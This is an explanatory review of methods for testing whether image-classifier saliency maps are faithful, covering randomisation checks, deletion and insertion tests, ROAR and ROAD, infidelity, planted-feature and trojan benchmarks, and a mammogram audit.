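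### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, turns this argument into two tests. The model randomisation test compares the maps before and after learned weights are replaced with random values. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no learned weights remain. Another randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. The label randomisation test compares the maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network can only memorise its training images. It fits the shuffled labels for more than 95% of them but does no better than chance on new images.

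The researchers tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST. They used four measures of similarity: the rank correlation of the signed scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average of each measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means two maps share some structure.

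| Method | Random weights, from the top layer down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit stays highlighted |

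Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, but guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps pixel by pixel, also fails. They also trained Inception v4 to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The guided backpropagation map for one X-ray looked almost the same after they replaced all the network's weights with random ones.

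Two details weaken these results a little. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. The maps do depend on those layers, but the paper confirmed that randomising the last layer leaves them unchanged. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure used. By structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

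### When only the signs change

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the correlation stayed well above zero, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised.

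This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the model changes. With a black baseline, the black background of a digit gets a score of zero from any network, so the two maps match on most of the image even if the networks' slopes are unrelated.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports Sundararajan and Taly's reply that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. This is a fair defence of the method, since the signs have a meaning, but it doesn't help someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values, who could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

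A saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output and still be accurate. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the output's slope with respect to that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, all nine are active or all are inactive, so the slope is constant. It changes only where the pattern of active units changes, which is typically at an edge. The gradient map therefore outlines edges even when the weights are random, while still giving that network's slopes exactly.

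### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014, and its clean, detailed pictures made it popular. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU units. Ordinary backpropagation passes a slope R back through a unit if the unit is active, and passes back zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires the slope to be positive:

R_below = R_above if the unit is active and R_above > 0, and 0 otherwise.

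If two active units receive slopes of 2 and −3, the method keeps the 2 and discards the −3. Repeating this at every layer removes most of the paths through which a unit lowers the class score, so the result is no longer the gradient of that score.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed why the pictures look so good. They started with a network with random weights and one convolutional layer, whose score for a class is

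f(x) = Σ V_ij · max(0, w_i·y_j),

where y_j is a small patch of the image, w_i is a filter and V_ij is the weight that connects the result to the class. For one patch, the gradient adds up the filters that are active on it, each multiplied by its weight V_ij. A filter is active only if w_i·y_j is positive, which means that it points at least partly in the direction of the patch.

Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive weights. When many of these filters are added, their components at right angles to the image patch cancel, while their components along the patch are all positive and build up, so the sum points in the direction of the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original photograph, whichever class the developer chose. In the ordinary gradient, about half the weights are negative, so the components along the patch also cancel and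 leave noise. For 3-by-3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

Trained filters respond to edges and other particular patterns, so guided backpropagation drops patches without those patterns and recovers only part of the image. The theory is weaker for trained filters. Nie and colleagues infer from similar weight histograms that the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer all have nearly the same guided map, but two units can have the same weights in different positions and respond to different things.

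Their experiments support the conclusion better than this argument does. When VGG-16 had trained convolutional layers but random fully connected ones, it gave almost the same guided map as when it was fully trained. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching to another class changed the guided maps much less than the gradient maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but barely affected the guided map.

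Guided backpropagation therefore reflects the patterns that the convolutional layers detect. It is nearly insensitive to the layers that turn those patterns into a decision, so it can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

### Other rules with the same fault

Sixt and colleagues found similar failures in many methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule, including the common αβ-rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When an αβ-rule is set to drop negative contributions, it divides each unit's relevance among the units below in non-negative shares. Passing relevance through many layers then multiplies many non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction, so the final map is almost the same regardless of the relevance assigned at the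 top layer.

A network with two units per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Let each unit send 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after ten the difference is about one part in ten million. Negative shares can prevent this. Shares of 1.5 and −0.5 still add up to 1, but the difference between the two explanations doubles at every layer.

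Sixt and colleagues tested 200 images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1 for the methods with this fault, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. On VGG-16, LRP without negative contributions gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. Its positive and negative contributions influence each other as they move down through the layers, and when the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, also avoids the problem. Using the basic rule for the last layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers helps only partly. In VGG-16, the last layers could then brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change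 the detail within them.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the fault partly because most ImageNet photographs show an object of only one class. A map that highlights the only object looks right whichever class the developer is explaining. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as the input information that the network uses, not as scores for the pixels. That reading may make the maps useful for some purposes, but they are no longer feature attributions.

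### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined the outcome of the sanity checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit, correct maps for the random and trained networks will both highlight it. The maps are then similar because of the dataset, not because the method is faulty.

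They designed tasks on which the correct maps should differ. In one, a network had to determine whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. They also placed two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained ResNet-18 to label only objects from one group of classes. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. On the tasks with several objects, it highlighted the one that determined the label.

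Yona and Greenfeld's result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't conflict with Nie and colleagues' account. Training on a new task can change the convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation does reflect. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, so their tests don't show that changing only the last layers changes the maps. Their evidence is also mostly example images.

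*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, model and task. That is right, but a developer usually has one such combination in mind. If the maps for that developer's network and photographs do not change under randomisation, it hardly helps that they would have changed on a task with half-digits.

### How much should the map change?

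Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get the best possible result. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two corresponding patches in the maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average, so the factor is close to zero. The grainy gradient maps of deep networks gain an advantage in the same way, at least when the measure compares individual pixels.

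They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the score can't depend on it whatever the upper layers are, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the weights are random and centred on zero, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to the next unit.

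Residual networks preserve even more, because each layer's input also bypasses that layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with their old values, and the LRP map barely changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented this small change in the model.

Some methods that scored poorly on the randomisation test did well on a test that hides image regions. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The team, which includes several of LRP's inventors, takes this as evidence that the randomisation test undervalues these methods. But in a photograph with one main object, any map that outlines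 the object can do well on the blurring test, even if the map would look the same for every class.

Binder and colleagues recommend treating randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the map changes at all, which seems the most sensible way to use it. The test is most convincing when it randomises the entire network, because no learned structure remains that could justify a similar map.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, try to repair the test instead. Their Smooth version averages each map over many noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map of the randomised network. This averaging reduces the advantage of grainy maps. As with SmoothGrad, the average describes a wider neighbourhood than the original map, so the test evaluates a slightly different explanation.

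Their Efficient version, as described in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), compares the maps' entropy, a measure of complexity, before and after full randomisation instead of comparing the maps pixel by pixel. A good method should produce a more complex map for the random network. Pure noise no longer gets a high score, because it is equally complex both times. But the test assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random network's, which the definition of faithfulness doesn't guarantee.

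No version of the test can establish that a map is correct. If all of a faithful method's maps were flipped from left to right, they would change exactly as much as the originals when the weights change, so they would pass even though they give almost every score to the wrong pixel. Still, a map that is supposed to describe what a network has learned must pass, and the test remains influential. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list guided backpropagation as the standard example of a method that fails.

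### The same function should get the same map

The converse demand is the axiom of implementation invariance, which LRP and DeepLIFT violate. Guided backpropagation violates it too.

For example, a network can compute the toy score's term min(x1, 1) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1) or as max(0, x1) − max(0, x1 − 1), which are equal whenever x1 is at least 0. At x1 = 2, the true slope is 0. In the first expression, the only ReLU is inactive, so guided backpropagation correctly gives 0. In the second, both ReLUs are active and receive slopes of 1 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation adds these to get 0, but guided backpropagation discards the −1 and gives 1.

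Grad-CAM violates the axiom because it depends on an inner layer. Someone could add a channel to the last convolutional layer that is always active in the top left corner and raises the "horse" logit by 5, then lower that logit's bias by 5. The network's outputs would stay the same for every image, but the Grad-CAM map for "horse" would gain a bright corner. Sixt and colleagues cite Viering and others, who made Grad-CAM maps look however they liked by slightly changing a model's architecture.

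The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the function's slopes. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE satisfy it because they use only the function's outputs, if they use the same masks for both networks. An edge detector also satisfies it, but fails the randomisation test, because it gives every network the same map. DeepLIFT passes the randomisation test but violates implementation invariance. Meeting one requirement therefore doesn't ensure that a method meets the other, and it has to meet both.

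### Equally accurate models with different maps

Two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different features, if those features are correlated. For example, if the features x1 and x2 are always equal, a model that outputs x1 is exactly as accurate as one that outputs x2. Lapuschkin and colleagues' two horse classifiers were a less extreme case. A faithful map reflects the features its model relies on, so the maps for such models have to differ.

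Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the scores.

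Suppose that training can produce one model in which feature j has the larger attribution and another in which feature k does. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. If it places j above k and is stable, it does so for both models, and is therefore unfaithful to the second. The same argument applies if it places k above j, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that both models exist, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They also show that we should expect such pairs of models when correlated features play interchangeable roles and training involves randomness.

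Their experiments show how often this matters. They trained 50 tree-based models with different random seeds on a table of 30 measurements from breast tumours, then ranked the features by average SHAP values. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons. Part of this came from evaluating each model on different patients, and that share fell to 23% with a fixed test set.

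Small neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above the same threshold. Random error in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since the figure was 11% when the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated only the KernelSHAP calculation. These experiments don't show how often retraining would reorder the regions of a photograph. However, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the proof also applies to the scores for a single image.

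Caraker and colleagues write that ranking two such features "reduces to a coin flip". That describes what happens when someone retrains the model, not what a map shows about an existing model. A ranking for one fixed classifier doesn't need to be stable across models, and sorting the features by that classifier's own scores gives one that is both faithful and complete. If two developers train the same architecture on the same photographs and get different maps, both maps may be right. But neither developer can tell from one map which features the task requires or which ones the next version of the network will use.

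Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of many retrained models and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. The average shows what a kind of model tends to learn, but it doesn't explain why a particular model made a particular decision, although they also recommend the averaged ranking for reports to regulators. If half the retrained models compute x1 and the other half compute x2, the average gives the two features equal credit. A bank that uses the model f = x1 would then tell a rejected applicant that x2 mattered as much as x1, even though changing x2 could not have affected the decision.

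## How can a map be tested when no correct map is known?

A saliency map can pass the randomisation test and still give most of its scores to the wrong pixels. The scores are hard to check because nobody has the correct map of a photograph for an ordinary trained classifier. Researchers have therefore compared maps with outlines drawn by people, removed the pixels that a map ranks highest, and built classifiers for which they already know the correct map.

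### Boxes drawn by people

Many datasets come with boxes or outlines around the objects, which makes these a convenient standard for testing maps. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls inside the box or outline. Other localisation scores measure how much of the map's total score lies inside it.

The outline shows where the horse is, but not what the classifier used to recognise it. The Fisher vector model relied on a source tag outside the outline, so a faithful map of it would score badly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out more generally that a model and a person can reach the same answer by different reasoning, so agreement with people is evidence only that a map is plausible.

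Localisation scores also need to be compared with chance. If the box fills 60% of the photograph, a random point hits it 60% of the time. Lesions in medical images are small, but they tend to appear in certain places. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, notes that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore the maps of trained classifiers.

A low localisation score alone doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the classifier doesn't use the object.

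### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests use the classifier's own behaviour instead of a person's outline. Deletion works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a neutral value, run the classifier and record the class score.
3. Replace the next few per cent, and continue.
4. Average the recorded scores. A lower average counts as better, because the score fell sooner.

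Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a leash. The classifier's "dog" score is 0.6 if at least one dog is visible, plus 0.4 if the leash is visible. These are the results for the three possible rankings:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion average | Scores during insertion | Insertion average |
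|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leash, dog, dog | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| Dog, dog, leash | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.73 |
| Dog, leash, dog | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.53 | 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.87 |

The ranking that scores best on insertion scores worst on deletion, and neither noise nor unnatural images cause the disagreement. Deleting one dog doesn't lower the classifier's score while the other is still visible, so a ranking does better on deletion if it starts with the leash. On insertion, it does better if it starts with a dog, because restoring one dog to a blank image raises the score by 0.6. Zhou and colleagues object to deletion in general because it undervalues redundant features like the dogs.

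Both tests also use only a map's ranking of the features. For the toy score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 at (2, 1), occlusion gives (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 0.5). Both rank x1 first, so both get the best possible deletion average of 0 when the test sets features to zero. The gradient, (0.5, 1), ranks x2 first and gets 0.5. The gradient gives the correct slopes, but deletion puts a map of sensitivities at a disadvantage because it measures the effect of large changes.

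The two tests also conflict on real classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) gives an example in which Guided Integrated Gradients ranks first under deletion and Blur Integrated Gradients ranks first under insertion.

### ROAR and ROAD

ROAR, short for remove and retrain, tries to stop the unnatural look of masked photographs from distorting the result. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a fixed colour, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because of this training, the masked test images are no longer unlike those the network was trained on. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

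The maps explain the original classifier, not the new network. Suppose the original classifier uses only x1, and x2 carries the same information. After the test removes x1, the new network learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so ROAR rejects a correct map. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) left ROAR out of their comparison in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* because, they argue, it measures how informative the pixels are in the data, not how much a given model relies on them.

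The holes can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it, but the new network can still infer the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a very poor score.

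They express this as an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels, x′ is the altered image, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class, the quantity the tester wants. The second is what the shape of the mask reveals about the class. The third offsets the second, but it vanishes if the network can work out the mask from the altered image, as it can when every removed pixel has the same reserved colour. In the left-or-right task with equally likely classes, the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the mask alone provides the 1 bit needed for perfect accuracy.

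Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the edges of the removed region are hard to detect. Neighbouring pixels may be missing too, so ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. Rong and colleagues found that with this fill, retraining no longer changed the results significantly. ROAD can therefore test the original network without retraining it, which takes up to 99% less computation.

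But ROAD has its own bias, which should help coarse maps like Grad-CAM's. Removing 1,000 pixels destroys more information when they form a blob than when they are scattered, because a single missing pixel is easier to reconstruct from its neighbours than the middle of a large hole.

### Infidelity

Deletion, insertion and ROAD reward only a good order. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and others in 2019, also checks the numbers. For a map e and a random change I that turns the image x into x − I, it is the expected squared error

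E[(I·e − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The term I·e is the drop in the score that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity is close to the fitting error in local function approximation, so it directly tests whether a map describes the function over a chosen neighbourhood.

For the toy score, let the changes set the first feature, the second or both to zero, with equal probability. The score actually drops by 2, 1 and 2. The gradient, (0.5, 1), predicts drops of 1, 1 and 2, so its infidelity is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. The average slopes that Integrated Gradients computes before its final multiplication, (0.75, 0.5), predict 1.5, 0.5 and 2, for an infidelity of 0.17. If the changes were tiny instead, the gradient would have almost no error and a lower infidelity than the average slopes.

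The formula multiplies the map by the size of the change, so the map's scores need to be per unit of input. The finished Integrated Gradients scores, (1.5, 0.5), are correct contributions, but the formula gives them 1.17 because they are in units of output. Gevaert and colleagues use a version that first rescales each map by the best single factor. This helps when a map is too large overall, but one factor can't convert contributions back into slopes when the features have different values.

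### The fill can decide the winner

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways of replacing pixels using the same maps. They tested three convolutional networks on pet photographs, ImageNet and brain scans. The first method set the selected pixels to zero, and the second used ROAD's average of neighbouring pixels. The third, which they call adversarial information masking, took the replacement pixels from a copy of the image that had been changed slightly to mislead the classifier.

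The table gives the accuracy lost when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first, as a share of the loss when all pixels are replaced. Each value is averaged over the steps up to half the image, and higher is better.

| Map | Zeros | Neighbouring pixels | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
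| SmoothGrad-CAM++ (a relative of Grad-CAM) | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.728 |
| Random ranking | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

When pixels are filled with zeros, the fine-grained maps score best and Grad-CAM does no better than a random ranking. With either of the other fills, Grad-CAM clearly beats both. A random ranking probably does as well as Grad-CAM with zeros because it scatters black dots across the photograph, and these ruin the prediction wherever they fall. Fine-grained maps also scatter their pixels, so they benefit too.

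The reverse test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and its results differ even when zeros replace the removed pixels. In this test, Grad-CAM preserved 0.788 of the accuracy on the same kind of scale, and Integrated Gradients only 0.542. On ImageNet with zeros, the two removal orders produced largely contradictory rankings of methods, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.31. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.82 with neighbouring pixels and 0.49 to 0.61 with adversarial values.

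Hsieh and colleagues argue that adversarial replacement is more reliable, partly because a random ranking gets almost the same result in both removal orders, as it should. For images, zeros did equally well on this check, so it is a weak reason to prefer adversarial values to zeros, and on ImageNet the neighbouring pixels gave more consistent rankings. Adversarial values also reveal where the classifier is vulnerable to small hostile changes, which need not be the parts of the image its prediction was based on. They rate SmoothGrad-CAM++ as the most faithful method under adversarial replacement and Grad-CAM under the other two fills, but the differences are far smaller than the variation between datasets and models.

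Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a similar problem with a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid patches in four ways and measured the average confidence during deletion on 116 test scans. Lower is better:

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Patches left out of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
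| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout follows the transformer's attention weights through its layers and scales them by gradients. With the "black" fill, a value ten standard deviations below the average and outside the range of the test scans, no method was more than 0.01 from a random ranking. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that all the maps were worthless. When the researchers instead left patches out of the attention calculation, the gap between Grad-CAM and a random ranking grew to 0.176.

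The same two methods led in every column, so the fill affected how well the test detected differences more than which methods did best. The classifier's 57% accuracy matters less than it may seem, because a faithful map should describe a poor classifier too.

Poolpol and colleagues point out another unfairness. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM explains one class at a time. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, the deletion result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. A test of one class's confidence therefore rewards a method simply for explaining that class specifically. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to questions like "why husky and not Shih Tzu?", which existing tests mostly don't cover.

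### Do the tests agree with each other?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, evaluated tests of saliency maps using methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire is reliable. They found that researchers calculated supposedly identical tests in different ways, which changed the results, and that the tests could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. Rankings of saliency methods based on these tests may therefore be untrustworthy.

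Gevaert and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with more than a dozen attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Correlations between most pairs of tests were fairly low, but those between different fills within one test were much higher. On ImageNet, the correlations between results with a constant colour, blur and random values were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that running a test with several fills is largely redundant.

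This need not contradict the results of Hsieh and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gevaert and colleagues correlated the results across images, one attribution method at a time. A photograph that the network classifies with high confidence may get a high deletion average whatever the fill, which produces a strong correlation even if the fill changes which method scores best. They also deleted at most 15% of the pixels, so their images stayed closer to real photographs. Following their advice may save computing time, but it's a risky way to choose between methods.

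The ranking of methods also depends on the dataset. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values and takes much more computation, outperformed DeepLIFT on most ImageNet images, with a success rate of 60% to 80% on most tests, but DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits. Even within a single dataset, the ranking usually varied a lot from image to image, so the method that does best on average may not be the best one for a particular image.

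Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) go further in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each contains hidden assumptions. The left-or-right task and the two dogs support the claim about hidden assumptions, but they don't show that the tests are meaningless. Deletion with a stated fill correctly answers a narrow question, but reporting the result as a general faithfulness score is misleading.

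### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build a classifier that has to use a known part of the image. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an early example, used photographs of scenes with objects pasted into them. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene, so attribution methods should give the object more credit in the first network. Some methods were more likely than others to highlight pixels that didn't matter. But Zhou and colleagues object that if an object and a scene both predict the label, the network may use either one.

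Zhou and colleagues closed this gap by ensuring that the original photographs could not predict the labels. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss. Then they altered only the images with one of the labels, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue of a region. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must have learned to detect the alteration. Of the 100 ResNet-34 networks they trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

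For those networks, Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all of the map's total score, ignoring signs, to fall on the region that could be altered. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score there. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have placed 40% there. Maps usually located a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, although the network could use its absence as evidence for the other label. As the networks became more accurate, only SHAP's watermark maps shifted steadily towards the right region.

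The expectation of nearly 100% is a little too strict for some of the alterations. A network may detect that a region is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case the surroundings also affect the output. This is less of a problem for the watermark. The resulting recommendation is still good. Before explaining a real model, developers should train one that must use a known feature and check that their method finds it.

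In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods using trojans, which are hidden rules planted in a network by tampering with its training data. They pasted small pictures, called triggers, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels. The network learned, for example, to classify almost any image with a smiley emoji on it as a bullfrog. The four pasted triggers worked 92% to 98% of the time. Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers, for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and correlated each map with the trigger's outline.

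The saliency methods were compared with an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Only occlusion beat it consistently. The gradient, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not. This is discouraging because the engineer in this test already has images containing the trigger, which should make the task easier. The test may also overstate how well occlusion works, because the trigger is a compact square and occlusion works by hiding compact squares.

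The methods look even worse when the same kind of test is scored by the average absolute difference between the map and the outline, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods score better than the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion score worse than a blank map on almost every image.

A blank map, with zero at every pixel, gives a developer no information, and its correlation with the outline isn't defined. Its average error is still low here because the trigger, at 64 by 64 pixels, covers only 8% of the image, so zero is correct for the other 92%. A map with 1 at every trigger pixel and 0.1 at every other pixel would make the trigger obvious to anyone, but its average error is 0.092, higher than the blank map's 0.082.

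A map with scores between 0 and 1 beats the blank one exactly when more than half of its total score lies on the trigger. With a trigger of this size, the average trigger pixel must score about 11 times as high as the average pixel elsewhere. A method that loses to the blank map spreads its scores widely, which is a fault in a debugging tool. But the loss doesn't show that the method failed to find the trigger.

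Both experiments use trained networks, so the exact correct scores are unknown. A network may use only the emoji's eyes, and a map that correctly marked just the eyes would then get a lower score. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. The benchmark has seven generators for tables of numbers, two for images and one for text. Each table comes with a network that isolates one behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another or a weight that depends on a second feature. For most of the tables, the tester can compare the attributions with known scores by mean squared error.

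Even here, researchers have to decide what the correct scores are. In one network, the output depends on a feature whose value is zero, and Lee and colleagues expect a good method to give that feature a non-zero score. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives it a score of zero, but this is an error only if we assume a different baseline.

For images, the benchmark pastes shapes or dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and measures how much of the map falls on the foreground. The image networks are trained rather than built by hand, so the foreground's outline is again only a reasonable guess at what they use.

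### An audit with controls

Jaheen's study of mammograms combines several of these tests, and its controls address the ambiguity in localisation scores. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. Jaheen asked whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study used 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients and three convolutional architectures. It trained five versions of each architecture on different sets of patients and tested each version only on patients who were not in its training data.

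One score was the pointing game. The other, called energy lift, compares the saliency per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

λ = log₂ [(share of saliency on the lesion / lesion area) / (share elsewhere / remaining breast area)].

A uniform map has an energy lift of 0 bits whatever the size of the lesion. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of the lesion's share of the saliency to its share of the breast's area. The median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, so if it receives 5% of the saliency, the ratio is about 4 and the energy lift is about 2 bits.

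The maps looked worse for dense breasts. Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts, compared with 58% in other breasts, and its energy lift was 0.86 bits lower. Integrated Gradients and occlusion also had gaps. These gaps alone don't show that the attribution methods are at fault.

Much of the gap came from differences in the type of cancer. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that all the methods located less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases removed 81% of Grad-CAM's gap in energy lift, all of Integrated Gradients' and about half of occlusion's. Occlusion's remaining gap of 0.56 bits was statistically significant, but it came mostly from one architecture and was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between methods.

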